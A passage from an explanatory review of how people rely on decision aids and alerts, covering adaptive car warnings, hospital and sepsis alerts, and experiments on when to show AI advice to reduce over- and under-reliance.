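The model's normal curves give the error rate for each cut-off. A participant with the average cut-offs would wrongly reject 69% of intact items when the middle-threshold aid showed red, and 34% when the low-threshold aid did. With the best unaided cut-off, she would wrongly reject 31%. False alarms from the middle-threshold aid would therefore more than double her error rate, while those from the low-threshold aid would raise it only slightly. Someone who saw only the 34% might mistake it for over-reliance. People accepted 35% of false alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, and that figure also needs to be compared with unaided errors.

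By this measure, under-reliance is the more common problem in these tasks. In the experiment with blurred digits, students could have reached a sensitivity of 3.03 with the better aids by following the lights, but they reached only 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, report that a person and an alarm together frequently do worse than the alarm would alone. As in the pattern-learning task, depending less on the aid would not help people.

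Users also change their overall threshold for reporting a target when an aid signals more often. Knocton and colleagues asked 70 adults to find mines in sonar images with an aid that was right in 83% of images. At one setting the aid had 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images, and at the other, 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Participants who did not know about the change reported mines more readily at the setting with more false alarms. Those who knew the false-alarm rate kept about the same threshold at both settings and trusted the aid more.

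The uninformed participants may have gone along with the aid, which flagged 57 images at one setting and 45 at the other. To test this, the researchers would have had to calculate separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged images. Neither setting made participants more accurate. They were right about 81% to 82% of the time with the aid and 84% in their second block without it.

### Alarms with more than two levels

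A likelihood alarm has several levels, so it can distinguish a probable threat from a possible one. Douer and Meyer's detector shows what this adds. Suppose a designer uses both of its thresholds at once, with red for evidence above the middle threshold, amber for evidence between the two and green for anything below the low one. Out of 100 items, 40 of them defective, the lights would come out like this:

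| Light | Items | Share defective |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 43 | 82% |
| Amber | 36 | 14% |
| Green | 21 | Under 1% |

The two-level alarm with a low threshold shows red for the first two groups, and only half of those items are defective. An amber level lets the user respond quickly to red, inspect amber items when she has time and rely on green. This should limit the damage from false alarms without adding misses, if people treat the levels differently. Meyer's finding that students kept responding to warnings that were not valid suggests that some users would respond to amber more than they should.

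### Why a redundant signal is not a false alarm

Unlike a false alarm, a redundant signal is correct, but the user already knows what it indicates. In signal detection theory it counts as a hit, so a conservative aid that works as intended withholds mostly hits.

This has an awkward consequence. Take the earlier illustration of a user who attends to 80 of 100 important events, with the same inattention detector. Suppose that the aid also wrongly ranks 20 of the 900 unimportant events as important, and that she happens to be attending to four of those. The two policies would then compare as follows:

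| | Liberal aid | Conservative aid |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 120 | 37 |
| Signals that are correct | 83% | 65% |
| Signals that are correct and needed | 17% | 43% |
| Silences about unimportant events | 100% | 92% |

The conservative aid gives fewer false alarms (13 instead of 20), but they make up a larger share of its signals. A good user watches real threats more than harmless objects, so the conservative aid removes a larger share of correct signals than of incorrect ones.

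Whether a conservative aid raises or lowers compliance should therefore depend on how users regard redundant signals. If users find them a nuisance, like false alarms, they should comply more, because more of the aid's signals are useful. If users see them as proof that the aid is working, they should comply less, because they get less of that proof. Redundant signals make the aid easy to check, since the user is already looking at the object and can see whether the signal is right.

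In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, people without an aid detected failures almost as accurately as people with a perfect alarm, and about half a second later, so the alarm mostly pointed out failures that people would soon have found themselves. People with the alarm still responded quickly when it sounded, which hints that correct but mostly redundant signals do not slow responses as false alarms do, at least over 40 minutes. However, nobody recorded how many failures participants had already noticed when the alarm began.

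The experiments on misses suggest how people might react to a conservative aid's silence. When a user is watching a dangerous ship and the aid does not highlight it, the omission looks like a miss. If she counts it as one, she will probably rely less on the aid's silence and check the screen more. Supporters of the conservative policy want this result, but it would come from a mistaken belief that the aid had failed to recognise the danger. The extra checking could also worsen her performance on other tasks, as it seems to have done for people with the miss-prone alarm.

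Explaining the policy might prevent this mistake, just as knowing the false-alarm rate steadied the thresholds of Knocton's participants. But a user who knows that the aid is silent because she is already watching has less reason to check elsewhere, so the explanation could also undo the reduction in over-reliance. A designer could instead borrow from likelihood alarms and mark important ships faintly if the user seems to be watching them and brightly if she seems to have missed them. The marks would show her that the aid had detected the danger, but they would also restore the complete list of important ships that the conservative policy was meant to withhold.

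## Warnings in cars and hospitals

Car makers and hospitals have used both policies. A car can warn whenever it detects danger, or it can first check whether the driver is watching the road. Hospital software can remind a doctor to prescribe a drug for every patient at risk, or only for those who have no prescription yet. The evidence from both fields concerns annoyance, reaction times and ignored alerts more than over-reliance.

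### How a car adapts its warnings to the driver

SAVE-IT, a US-government-funded research programme in the 2000s, fitted a car with lane and collision warnings that had two modes. In the always-on mode, which works like a liberal aid, the car gave the same warnings wherever the driver was looking. In the adaptive mode, a camera on the steering column tracked which way the driver's head was turned, and the car changed its warnings accordingly. *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype* (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008) describes the rules for these changes.

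The lane rule is close to a pure conservative policy. The always-on mode warned whenever the car crossed a lane marking at 45 mph or more without a turn signal. The adaptive mode suppressed that warning if the driver's head had faced forward at any moment in the previous two seconds.

The collision rule changed the timing. The car assumed that a driver takes a certain time to react and then brakes at about half the force of gravity (roughly 4.9 m/s²). It warned her at the last moment when that would still prevent a crash. For a car closing on a slower one at a steady speed v, the rule comes to

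warning distance = v × assumed reaction time + v² ÷ (2 × 4.9)

The adaptive mode assumed a longer reaction time the longer the driver had looked away. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with the driver not yet braking, the rule gives these distances:

| Mode and head position | Assumed reaction time | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on, any position | 2.6 s | 36 m |
| Adaptive, facing forward | 0.6 s | 16 m |
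| Adaptive, turned away for 1 s | 2.5 s | 35 m |
| Adaptive, turned away for over 2 s | 3.6 s | 46 m |

A driver who is facing forward will usually brake or change lanes before she gets within 16 metres, so the delay often means she gets no warning. If she is already braking and facing forward, the adaptive mode suppresses the warning.

The car in the last row does more than a conservative aid, because it warns an inattentive driver earlier than the always-on mode would. *A Final Report of SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology* (Smith, Bakowski and Witt, 2008) calls this positive adaptation, which is mainly meant to improve safety. It uses the term negative adaptation for weakening or withholding warnings when the driver is attentive, mainly to make them less annoying. A car can do either without the other, so evidence that earlier warnings help distracted drivers does not show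 that withholding warnings from attentive drivers is safe.

### Results from the simulator

The case for withholding warnings depends on the assumption that attentive drivers don't need them. Smith and colleagues cite the 100-Car Study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States and found that 13 of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead involved inattention to the road.

They tested the assumption in a driving simulator by making the car in front brake unexpectedly. Some drivers were busy with a visual task at the time. Each driver got a red flash, a red flash with a tone, or no warning. The table shows how many of the braking events ended in a collision.

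| Warning | Distracted drivers | Attentive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 3 of 19 |
| Red flash | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Red flash and tone | 3 of 17 | 3 of 20 |

The full warning cut the collision rate among distracted drivers from 75% to 18% but made no detectable difference for attentive drivers. Smith and colleagues concluded that suppressing warnings for attentive drivers was unlikely to reduce safety much.

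That conclusion is plausible, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the full warning on attentive drivers extends about 23 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers also knew who was distracted because they had assigned the distracting task. A real car has to estimate whether a driver is distracted, and will sometimes withhold a warning from one who is.

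Lane warnings seemed even less useful to attentive drivers. When a simulated gust of wind pushed the car sideways, drivers who were watching the road and had no warning began to correct its course after 0.67 seconds on average, and many did not notice that anything had happened.

The simulator also provided good evidence for warning distracted drivers earlier. They braked 2.26 seconds after the car ahead did when the warning came half a second into the event, and 3.11 seconds after when the warning came a second later. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in the 0.85 seconds saved.

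Adding a warning where the driver was looking did not help. Drivers who got an icon on the centre console as well as the flash on the windscreen took 1.51 seconds to release the accelerator, compared with 1.36 seconds for those who got only the flash, although the difference was not significant. This is a slight reason to be cautious about the arrow that Durant and colleagues draw at the user's point of gaze. But their user only has to look across a display, whereas a driver has to look up from the console and find the danger on the road.

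An earlier SAVE-IT experiment found some support for adapting warnings to visual distraction, but none for adapting them to a purely mental task. The car's adaptive mode therefore treats a driver who is facing the road as attentive, even if she is absorbed in a phone call. One driver in the road trial noticed this problem and preferred always-on warnings for moments when the driver's mind is "out to lunch".

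### Trials on a track and on public roads

LeBlanc and colleagues tested the car with 26 drivers on a closed track. Each driver completed one trial in each mode. In each trial, a vehicle ahead, towing a lightweight dummy car, braked unexpectedly while the driver was typing an address into the navigation system. In 27 of the 52 trials, the driver was looking away until the warning came. In those 27, drivers in the adaptive mode braked significantly sooner after the vehicle ahead began to slow down (p < .05).

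The two modes are hard to compare fairly because, in the adaptive mode, a driver who glanced up got a later warning and often had time to brake first, which removed that trial from the analysis. Drivers in the remaining 10 adaptive and 17 always-on trials may have been looking away for different lengths of time. The difference between modes was not significant across all 52 attempts, nor among the seven drivers who were surprised in both modes (p = .115). LeBlanc and colleagues describe the evidence as weak.

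Twelve of the drivers then took the car around a route of about 84 miles on public roads, once in each mode, though one did not finish the adaptive drive. The adaptive mode gave far fewer warnings:

| Warnings per 100 miles | Always-on | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Collision | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The researchers used the car's records to identify 53 moments in the adaptive drives when the always-on mode would have given a collision warning and the adaptive mode did not. The driver appeared attentive on video every time, though one took a risk by repeatedly looking away from a slowing vehicle while changing lanes. No incident resulted.

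The ten remaining lane warnings were no better targeted. None went to a driver who had stopped watching the road, because these drivers had almost no lapses in attention. Eight came from errors in tracking the driver's head. In the other two, the driver had turned towards a mirror but was still checking the road with their eyes.

These trials give conflicting evidence on whether a conservative policy leaves users with a larger share of false alarms. On the road, false collision warnings fell from 19% of all collision warnings (12 of 62) to 9% (2 of 23). LeBlanc and colleagues also applied the adaptive rule to 169 collision warnings from an earlier field test. False warnings about objects outside the car's path made up 51% of the full set, but 69% of the 26 warnings that the rule would probably not have delayed. Drivers had looked away more often when nothing ahead posed a threat. The field-test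 result is based on more warnings, but the researchers had to judge from video how the rule would have worked.

### What the drivers thought

Drivers reported less annoyance with unnecessary lane warnings in the adaptive mode, averaging 1.09 compared with 2.25 in the always-on mode (p < .01). The scale ran from 1 (no annoyance) to 5 (extreme), with 0 for drivers who had not received a warning. Six of the 11 drivers had no lane warnings in the adaptive mode. If all six answered 0, the other five averaged 2.4, slightly above the always-on average. The adaptive mode may have reduced annoyance only because most drivers received no lane warnings. That is still a benefit, but it does not show that drivers found the remaining warnings more acceptable.

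The same scoring problem affects the one significant result in favour of the always-on mode. Drivers said it gave appropriate lane warnings more often, with an average of 4.25 compared with 2.36 on a scale up to 6. If the six drivers without warnings again answered 0, the other five averaged 5.2, which would reverse the result.

When the researchers asked drivers which mode they preferred, two chose the adaptive mode, two chose the always-on mode, six wanted both, and one wanted to be able to switch between them. Drivers reported no significant difference between the modes in how often the warnings worked as they expected. This is mild evidence against the concern that a conservative aid seems unpredictable, but each driver used each mode for only about two hours.

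The questionnaires covered usefulness, satisfaction, annoyance and willingness to buy, but not trust. The researchers also did not set out to test whether either mode led people to look away more, the behaviour that would best show over-reliance on a driving aid. Two hours with an experimenter in the back seat would have been a poor test of it.

### Useful warnings that the adaptive rule would delay

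Serious conflicts were too rare in the road trial to show whether suppressing warnings was dangerous, so LeBlanc and colleagues turned to two larger field tests in which drivers had used cars with always-on warnings for four weeks. In the first week, the cars gave no warnings but recorded when they would have. The researchers watched video from 236 of those silent lane warnings. In every one, the driver's head had faced forward at some point in the previous two seconds, so the adaptive rule would have suppressed them all. None of the 236 would clearly have brought an inattentive driver's attention back to the road.

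The collision warnings gave more reason for concern. Earlier reviewers had picked out 30 as potentially useful. The adaptive rule would probably have delayed 16 of these, about half, and advanced only one. Its effect on the other 13 was unclear. It would have delayed a larger share, 85%, of the 169 ordinary warnings. On closer review, the researchers thought eight of the 30 had clear potential to improve safety, and the rule might have delayed four of those.

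Even with the delays, probably none of the 30 situations would have ended in a crash. The average driver hits the back of another vehicle about once in 117 years, and the field test covered about eight years' worth of driving with warnings switched on. LeBlanc and colleagues also point out that SAVE-IT's always-on warnings came unusually early. They suggest that a car on the market should warn late by default and earlier when the driver looks away, which would avoid delaying any warnings.

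The lane rule has another weakness, which the trials did not test. A driver who repeatedly looks at her phone for a second and a half and then at the road for half a second spends three quarters of her time looking at the phone. She never gets a lane warning, because her head faces forward at least once every two seconds. A drowsy driver whose head faces forward can also drift out of her lane without a warning. SAVE-IT's designers assumed that a separate system would detect drowsiness.

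### Drivers who switch warnings off

Warnings help only those drivers who leave them on. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars brought to US dealerships for servicing. Systems to prevent frontal crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane systems were on in only 51%.

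The gap fits the SAVE-IT finding that most lane warnings are about something the driver already knows, and it gives designers a practical argument for the conservative policy. Suppose an always-on lane warning covers every lapse, but only 51% of drivers leave it on. A conservative version that catches 80% of lapses would cover more lapses overall if at least 64% of drivers left it on. But it is unknown whether suppressing redundant warnings would persuade that many drivers to do so, and some may dislike lane systems for other reasons, such as the sound or a tug on the steering wheel.

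Switch-off rates are also a poor measure of over-reliance. They rule it out for people who turn a warning off, but they don't show whether those who leave it on are using it sensibly, ignoring it, or looking at their phones because they expect it to alert them to danger.

### What Euro NCAP rewards and EU law requires

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, now gives its highest ratings only to cars that adjust the sensitivity of their assistance systems to the driver's state. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 15 points for handling distraction. Cars can earn 5.5 of them by warning a distracted driver and the other 9.5 by changing how readily the safety systems respond.

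Euro NCAP's protocol requires collision warnings or automatic braking to activate at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that minimum amounts to only two metres, whereas SAVE-IT's adaptive mode varied the distance by 30 metres. Lane systems must be less sensitive for attentive drivers, and makers may adopt a fully conservative policy by suppressing lane warnings entirely for those drivers.

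The protocol also covers drivers who keep glancing at a phone, whom SAVE-IT could miss. It counts a driver as distracted once she has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The driver in the example above would reach that total after about 13 seconds. The car's safety systems must then stay more sensitive until at least two seconds after the distraction ends, so a single glance at the road does not restore the normal settings.

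Euro NCAP gives a car no points for warning drivers that they are distracted when they check their mirrors, since checking mirrors is part of driving, but it does give points for making the car's safety systems more sensitive during those checks. In the SAVE-IT road trial, the adaptive mode gave five collision warnings that the always-on mode would not have given, all while drivers were checking mirrors or side windows to change lanes. LeBlanc and colleagues counted most of these warnings as errors because the camera had missed brief glances forward. By Euro NCAP's reasoning, extra sensitivity at such moments can be right even for careful drivers, because they cannot watch the mirror and the car ahead at the same time.

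EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, require a warning when the driver keeps looking down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. Inattention alone triggers the warning, whether or not there is danger ahead. These rules do not require makers to adjust collision or lane warnings to the driver's gaze.

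Neither document is evidence that the policies work. Euro NCAP awards points for how a car responds in tests, and those points don't measure whether drivers come to rely on the car too much.

### Hospital alerts and treatment already ordered

In a hospital, the closest equivalent of a driver who is already watching the road is a doctor who has already acted. If a patient is at risk of blood clots, a liberal alert prompts the doctor to consider preventive treatment whether or not she has ordered it. A conservative alert appears only if the patient's record shows no such order.

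Software can detect a doctor's drug order more easily than a driver's attention, but an order can also be misleading. The doctor may have ordered the wrong dose, or the nurse may not have given the drug. If there is no order, the doctor may have forgotten, or she may have decided against treatment because the patient is bleeding. The software will treat both as lapses unless she has recorded her reason in a form it can read.

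An alert of this conservative kind improved care in a large trial. Kucher, Koo and colleagues (2005), in *Electronic Alerts to Prevent Venous Thromboembolism among Hospitalized Patients*, used software to find 2,506 patients at risk of clots who had no preventive treatment. The software alerted the doctors of about half the patients, chosen at random. Doctors who got an alert ordered preventive treatment more than twice as often, and 4.9% of their patients developed clots within 90 days, compared with 8.2% in the other group. Most alerts still did not lead to treatment. The trial compared a conservative alert with no alert, so a liberal one might have worked equally well. It also could not show whether doctors became less careful with patients who triggered no alert.

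Most of the evidence on liberal alerts concerns how often clinicians override them, meaning they dismiss the alert and carry on. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. An override is under-reliance only if the alert was right for that patient, so these figures don't prove that doctors ignore useful warnings, though they are often taken as proof. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overrides and judged about half of them appropriate.

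Override rates are even less informative about over-reliance. If an irrelevant interaction warning leads a doctor to cancel a drug her patient needs, the records show an accepted alert. They contain no entry when a doctor doesn't check for an interaction because no alert appeared.

Some evidence suggests that redundant alerts make clinicians less responsive. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied reminders in primary care. Clinicians became about 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-point rise in the percentage of their reminders that were repeats for the same patient. This supports the idea that people treat redundant signals as a nuisance rather than as reassurance that the system is working. But the study was observational, and some reminders may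 have been both repeated and rejected because they did not suit the patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Filtering out redundant alerts helps only if redundancy is the main problem, which it was not for one widely used hospital alert. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

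Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Clinicians gave antibiotics promptly in 660 of the 843 cases it caught, so only 183 alerts, or 2.6% of all alerts, identified a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Removing the 660 redundant alerts would have raised that share only to 2.9%, because 6,128 of the alerts were false alarms. In the SAVE-IT road trial, by contrast, 81 of the 93 lane warnings in the always-on mode were correct that the car was crossing a line, but the drivers usually knew it already. A conservative policy can remove most of these unnecessary lane warnings, but not most of the 6,128 false alarms, because the aid needs better evidence of danger to avoid those.

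Redundancy can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests such as blood cultures, and those orders enter the record that the model uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the Epic model did little better than chance on predictions it made before clinicians had begun to act, which are the only predictions a conservative alert would show.

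These results apply to the original model, mostly at one hospital. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures do not measure the newer version's accuracy.

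## Experiments on AI advice shown always or only when needed

A hospital alert that appears only when a doctor has not ordered treatment responds to what she has done, whether or not she was right. In several experiments on AI advice, the aid also estimates whether the person is wrong, or whether she trusts the AI too much or too little. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice. Because the advice is usually a proposed answer, the results are better evidence about when to show fixed advice than about when to show a cue.

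### Two ways to count over-reliance

Several of these experiments count over-reliance by applying the switching and agreement measures described earlier to cases where the AI is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter measure, which counts only cases where people change a right answer to match the AI's wrong one.

The looser measure counts every final answer that agrees with a wrong AI, including mistakes that people would have made alone. The two measures can give opposite results, as in the face-matching experiment described below.

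### Advice shown when the person is likely to be wrong

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested when to give advice in an experiment with 1,096 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. For some defendants, the worker then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise her own.

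The five groups differed in when they saw this advice. One group never saw it, one always saw it, and one saw it at random times. The fourth group saw it only when a trained model, given the worker's own estimate, predicted that the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth. The fifth saw it exactly when it was closer to the truth, which is possible only in an experiment where the outcome is already known.

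The table shows each group's average score (1 minus the squared error) and its error rates when estimates above 30% count as "high risk".

| When advice appeared | Score | Defendants who kept the terms but got a high-risk rating | Defendants who broke the terms but got a low-risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
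| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| When it really would help | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

People scored significantly higher when the model chose when to show advice than when advice was always shown. Showing advice at random times did not produce this gain, so showing less advice was not enough. This is one of the better tests of timing because the advice had the same content in every group and the random group served much the same purpose as a yoked control.

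The model's timing also reduced one kind of error while increasing another. About a third of the defendants in the data broke the terms. At that rate, switching from constant advice to the model's timing would prevent about 102 wrongful high-risk ratings per 1,000 defendants but cause about 31 more wrongful low-risk ones. Total errors would fall from roughly 393 to 322. A court that considers a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a wrongful high-risk rating should still prefer constant advice.

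The way Noti and Chen trained the model may explain the trade-off. Suppose a worker estimates a 20% risk and the algorithm estimates 40%. If the algorithm is right, there is a 60% chance that the defendant will keep the terms, which would make the worker's estimate closer to the outcome. A model trained to favor the estimate likely to be closer will therefore withhold the advice, and the defendant will get a low-risk rating. If the estimates are reversed, the model will show the advice. Since most defendants keep the terms, such a model will mostly show advice that lowers people's estimates. Any aid trained to intervene when a person is likely to be wrong could have the same problem if one kind of error is rarer but more serious.

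People also followed advice more when they got less of it. When the two estimates differed, workers adopted the algorithm's exact figure 74% of the time if the model chose when to give advice, 68% if the timing was random, and only 31% if advice was constant. Even within the random group, workers who got less advice tended to follow it more (the correlation was −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. Random timing doesn't make advice more accurate, so people seem to have responded to its rarity. People might likewise comply more with a conservative aid's rarer cues, whether or not those cues are right.

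Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and workers who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Workers without advice predicted zero for 10.5% of defendants, and were more accurate than usual when they did. With advice timed by the model, the figure was 11%. People who saw constant advice had apparently learned to copy one of the algorithm's weaknesses, a form of over-reliance that neither measure would detect.

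This trigger responds to error rather than inattention. On the naval screen described earlier, the operator has marked ships 1 to 5 and the aid ranks ships 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 highest. An error-triggered aid would highlight ships 4, 5, 6 and 7, where her marks disagree with the ranking, even if she was looking at them. It could catch misjudgements that a conservative aid misses. But every highlight would be a recommendation to change her marking, which she could follow without thinking.

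### Advice on request or after a disagreement

An aid can also give advice only when the user asks for it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported that several methods of making people think before they saw the AI's explanations reduced over-reliance. One of these methods was to show the explanations only on request. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the study combined the results of the different methods, so it is hard to tell whether this one was effective on its own.

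Kokje and colleagues compared showing AI advice automatically with showing it only on request. Their 80 participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. Its answer appeared beside the photographs in half the trials. In the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When participants had to ask for the AI's advice, they did slightly worse if the AI was right (p = .049) and slightly better, though not significantly, if it was wrong. The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, partly because people never see some of the good advice.

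Participants were more likely to follow the AI's answer when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. Those who asked for the score then followed the AI less, apparently because they asked when they already doubted its answer. A request can be a sign of uncertainty about the task or distrust of the AI, depending on what the user can ask for. Requests are a poor sign of inattention, since a user who has overlooked something doesn't know to ask.

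In the third experiment, the aid spoke up only when it disagreed. The 86 participants first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their minds. In other trials, the same people saw the AI's answer beside the photographs from the start. The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of mistakes, out of 3,440 decisions in each condition:

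| Participants' mistakes | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 192 | 138 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73 | 97 |
| Total | 265 | 235 |

Overall accuracy fell, but not significantly. With advice shown after a disagreement, participants did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. This trade-off is the opposite of the one in the researchers' general conclusion.

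Kokje and colleagues report less over-reliance in this condition because they count only the 31 times that participants switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's advice. In the other 66 cases, participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. But the 73 mistakes in the first column must also include some that people would have made alone. Leaving such mistakes out of only one column makes showing advice only after a disagreement look better than it was.

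A comparison with unaided answers is fairer. The AI was wrong in 258 trials in each condition. Participants made the same mistake as the AI in 66 of them (26%) before any advice could appear, and in 73 (28%) when they saw its answer from the start. Wrong advice shown from the start therefore seems to have caused few extra mistakes, while wrong advice shown after a disagreement led people to abandon a right answer 31 times. The numbers are small, and people may have answered less carefully the first time because they expected a second chance. Even so, the results don't support the idea that this kind of delay reduces over-reliance.

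An aid that stays silent when it agrees also cannot correct mistakes it shares with the user, such as the 66 in this experiment. Constant advice would not have corrected them either, because the AI would have recommended the same wrong answers. But participants knew that silence meant agreement, so they could have taken it as confirmation. They could not revise an answer after the AI stayed silent, so the experiment could not measure whether silence made them less willing to reconsider.

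### Adapting help to a person's habits

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) adapted help to how much each person generally over-relied. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as they could, solving a logic puzzle to find the right medicine for each one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.

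The researchers planted probe questions, puzzles with a deliberately wrong recommendation, to identify people who over-relied. In a first experiment with 147 people, two probe questions were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half that over-relied more. Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones, since even careful people may follow a wrong recommendation when a puzzle is hard.

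In the second experiment, 526 people spent about six minutes answering two probe questions and then got one of four kinds of help. Some saw a recommendation before every decision. Others saw a recommendation before their first answer, after it or not at all, at random. The rest got either a policy matched to their own type or the one meant for the other type.

The policy for over-reliers withheld every wrong recommendation. The policy for everyone else nearly always showed the recommendation first, because careful people could check a wrong one and still save time. The table shows participants' accuracy minus that of the AI they used, in percentage points.

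| Help | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's type | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Matched to the other type | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Always before the decision | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the matched policy than with any other. Results did not differ significantly between policies for the other participants or for the whole group, whose average was the same with the matched policy as with constant advice.

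The gain for over-reliers also depended on an unrealistic assumption. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the matched policy could withhold every wrong recommendation and no correct ones. A real AI cannot identify its errors so precisely. Suppose an AI gave wrong recommendations on 20 of 100 puzzles, and was uncertain about 70% of those and 15% of the rest. The policy would then withhold 14 wrong recommendations and 12 correct ones, and users would lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

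The more careful participants provide some of the best evidence for the conservative policy's central argument. They followed 18% of wrong recommendations with the random mixture, but 41% with their matched policy, which nearly always gave a recommendation first. In the first experiment, everyone had the random mixture for ten minutes, and the careful participants later followed about 22% of wrong recommendations whichever policy they moved to. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned to verify recommendations when they saw a mixture of help.

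An aid that doesn't always help may therefore keep some people checking. But this was an exploratory analysis, and some of the recommendations in the random mixture came after participants had given their own answer. That timing alone could make people less likely to follow them. The mixture was also the worst policy for over-reliers, who most need the help of a conservative policy.

A trigger based on a person's habits detects inattention less directly than one based on a single answer. Two probe questions can identify someone who tends to accept wrong advice, but not what she is overlooking at a particular moment.

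In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose among four types of assistance. In this method, software learns from feedback which actions bring the greatest reward. The choice of assistance depended on factors such as the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking hard. The researchers could reward the software for accurate decisions or for helping the person learn.

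Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos then compared this kind of help with constant advice in two experiments, which Harvard's engineering school described in 2026. The 316 participants in one and 964 in the other chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The software could show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, depending on the AI's confidence and the participant's skill and need for cognition. In both experiments, people made significantly more accurate decisions with software trained for accuracy than with software that always showed a recommendation and an explanation.

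Higher accuracy could come from accepting bad advice less often or good advice more often. The software varied both the content and the timing of its help, so the results do not isolate the effect of withholding advice.

### Explanations triggered by trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, always showed the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and varied when an explanation appeared. They had 30 people in each group answer science questions and 20 doctors in each group diagnose patients from a list of symptoms. For each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

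These ratings predicted what participants did next when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it after averaging the decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so it is not comparable to the correlation of 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found between trust and acceptance.

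In one experiment, the AI explained why its answer was right, but only when trust was 4 or lower. In another, it explained why its answer might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8. The table compares results at these trust levels with and without the explanations. Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

| | Supporting explanation when trust was low | Counter-explanation when trust was high |
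|---|---|---|
| Error it aimed to reduce | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

Here total inappropriate reliance fell, so participants were not just trading one error for the other. When the researchers used both kinds of explanation with the same people, the benefits added up. A test using a real language model, with 30 people in each of two groups, showed a similar pattern. Under-reliance at low-trust moments was 44% with adaptive explanations and 65% without, and over-reliance at high-trust moments was 42% with them and 56% without.

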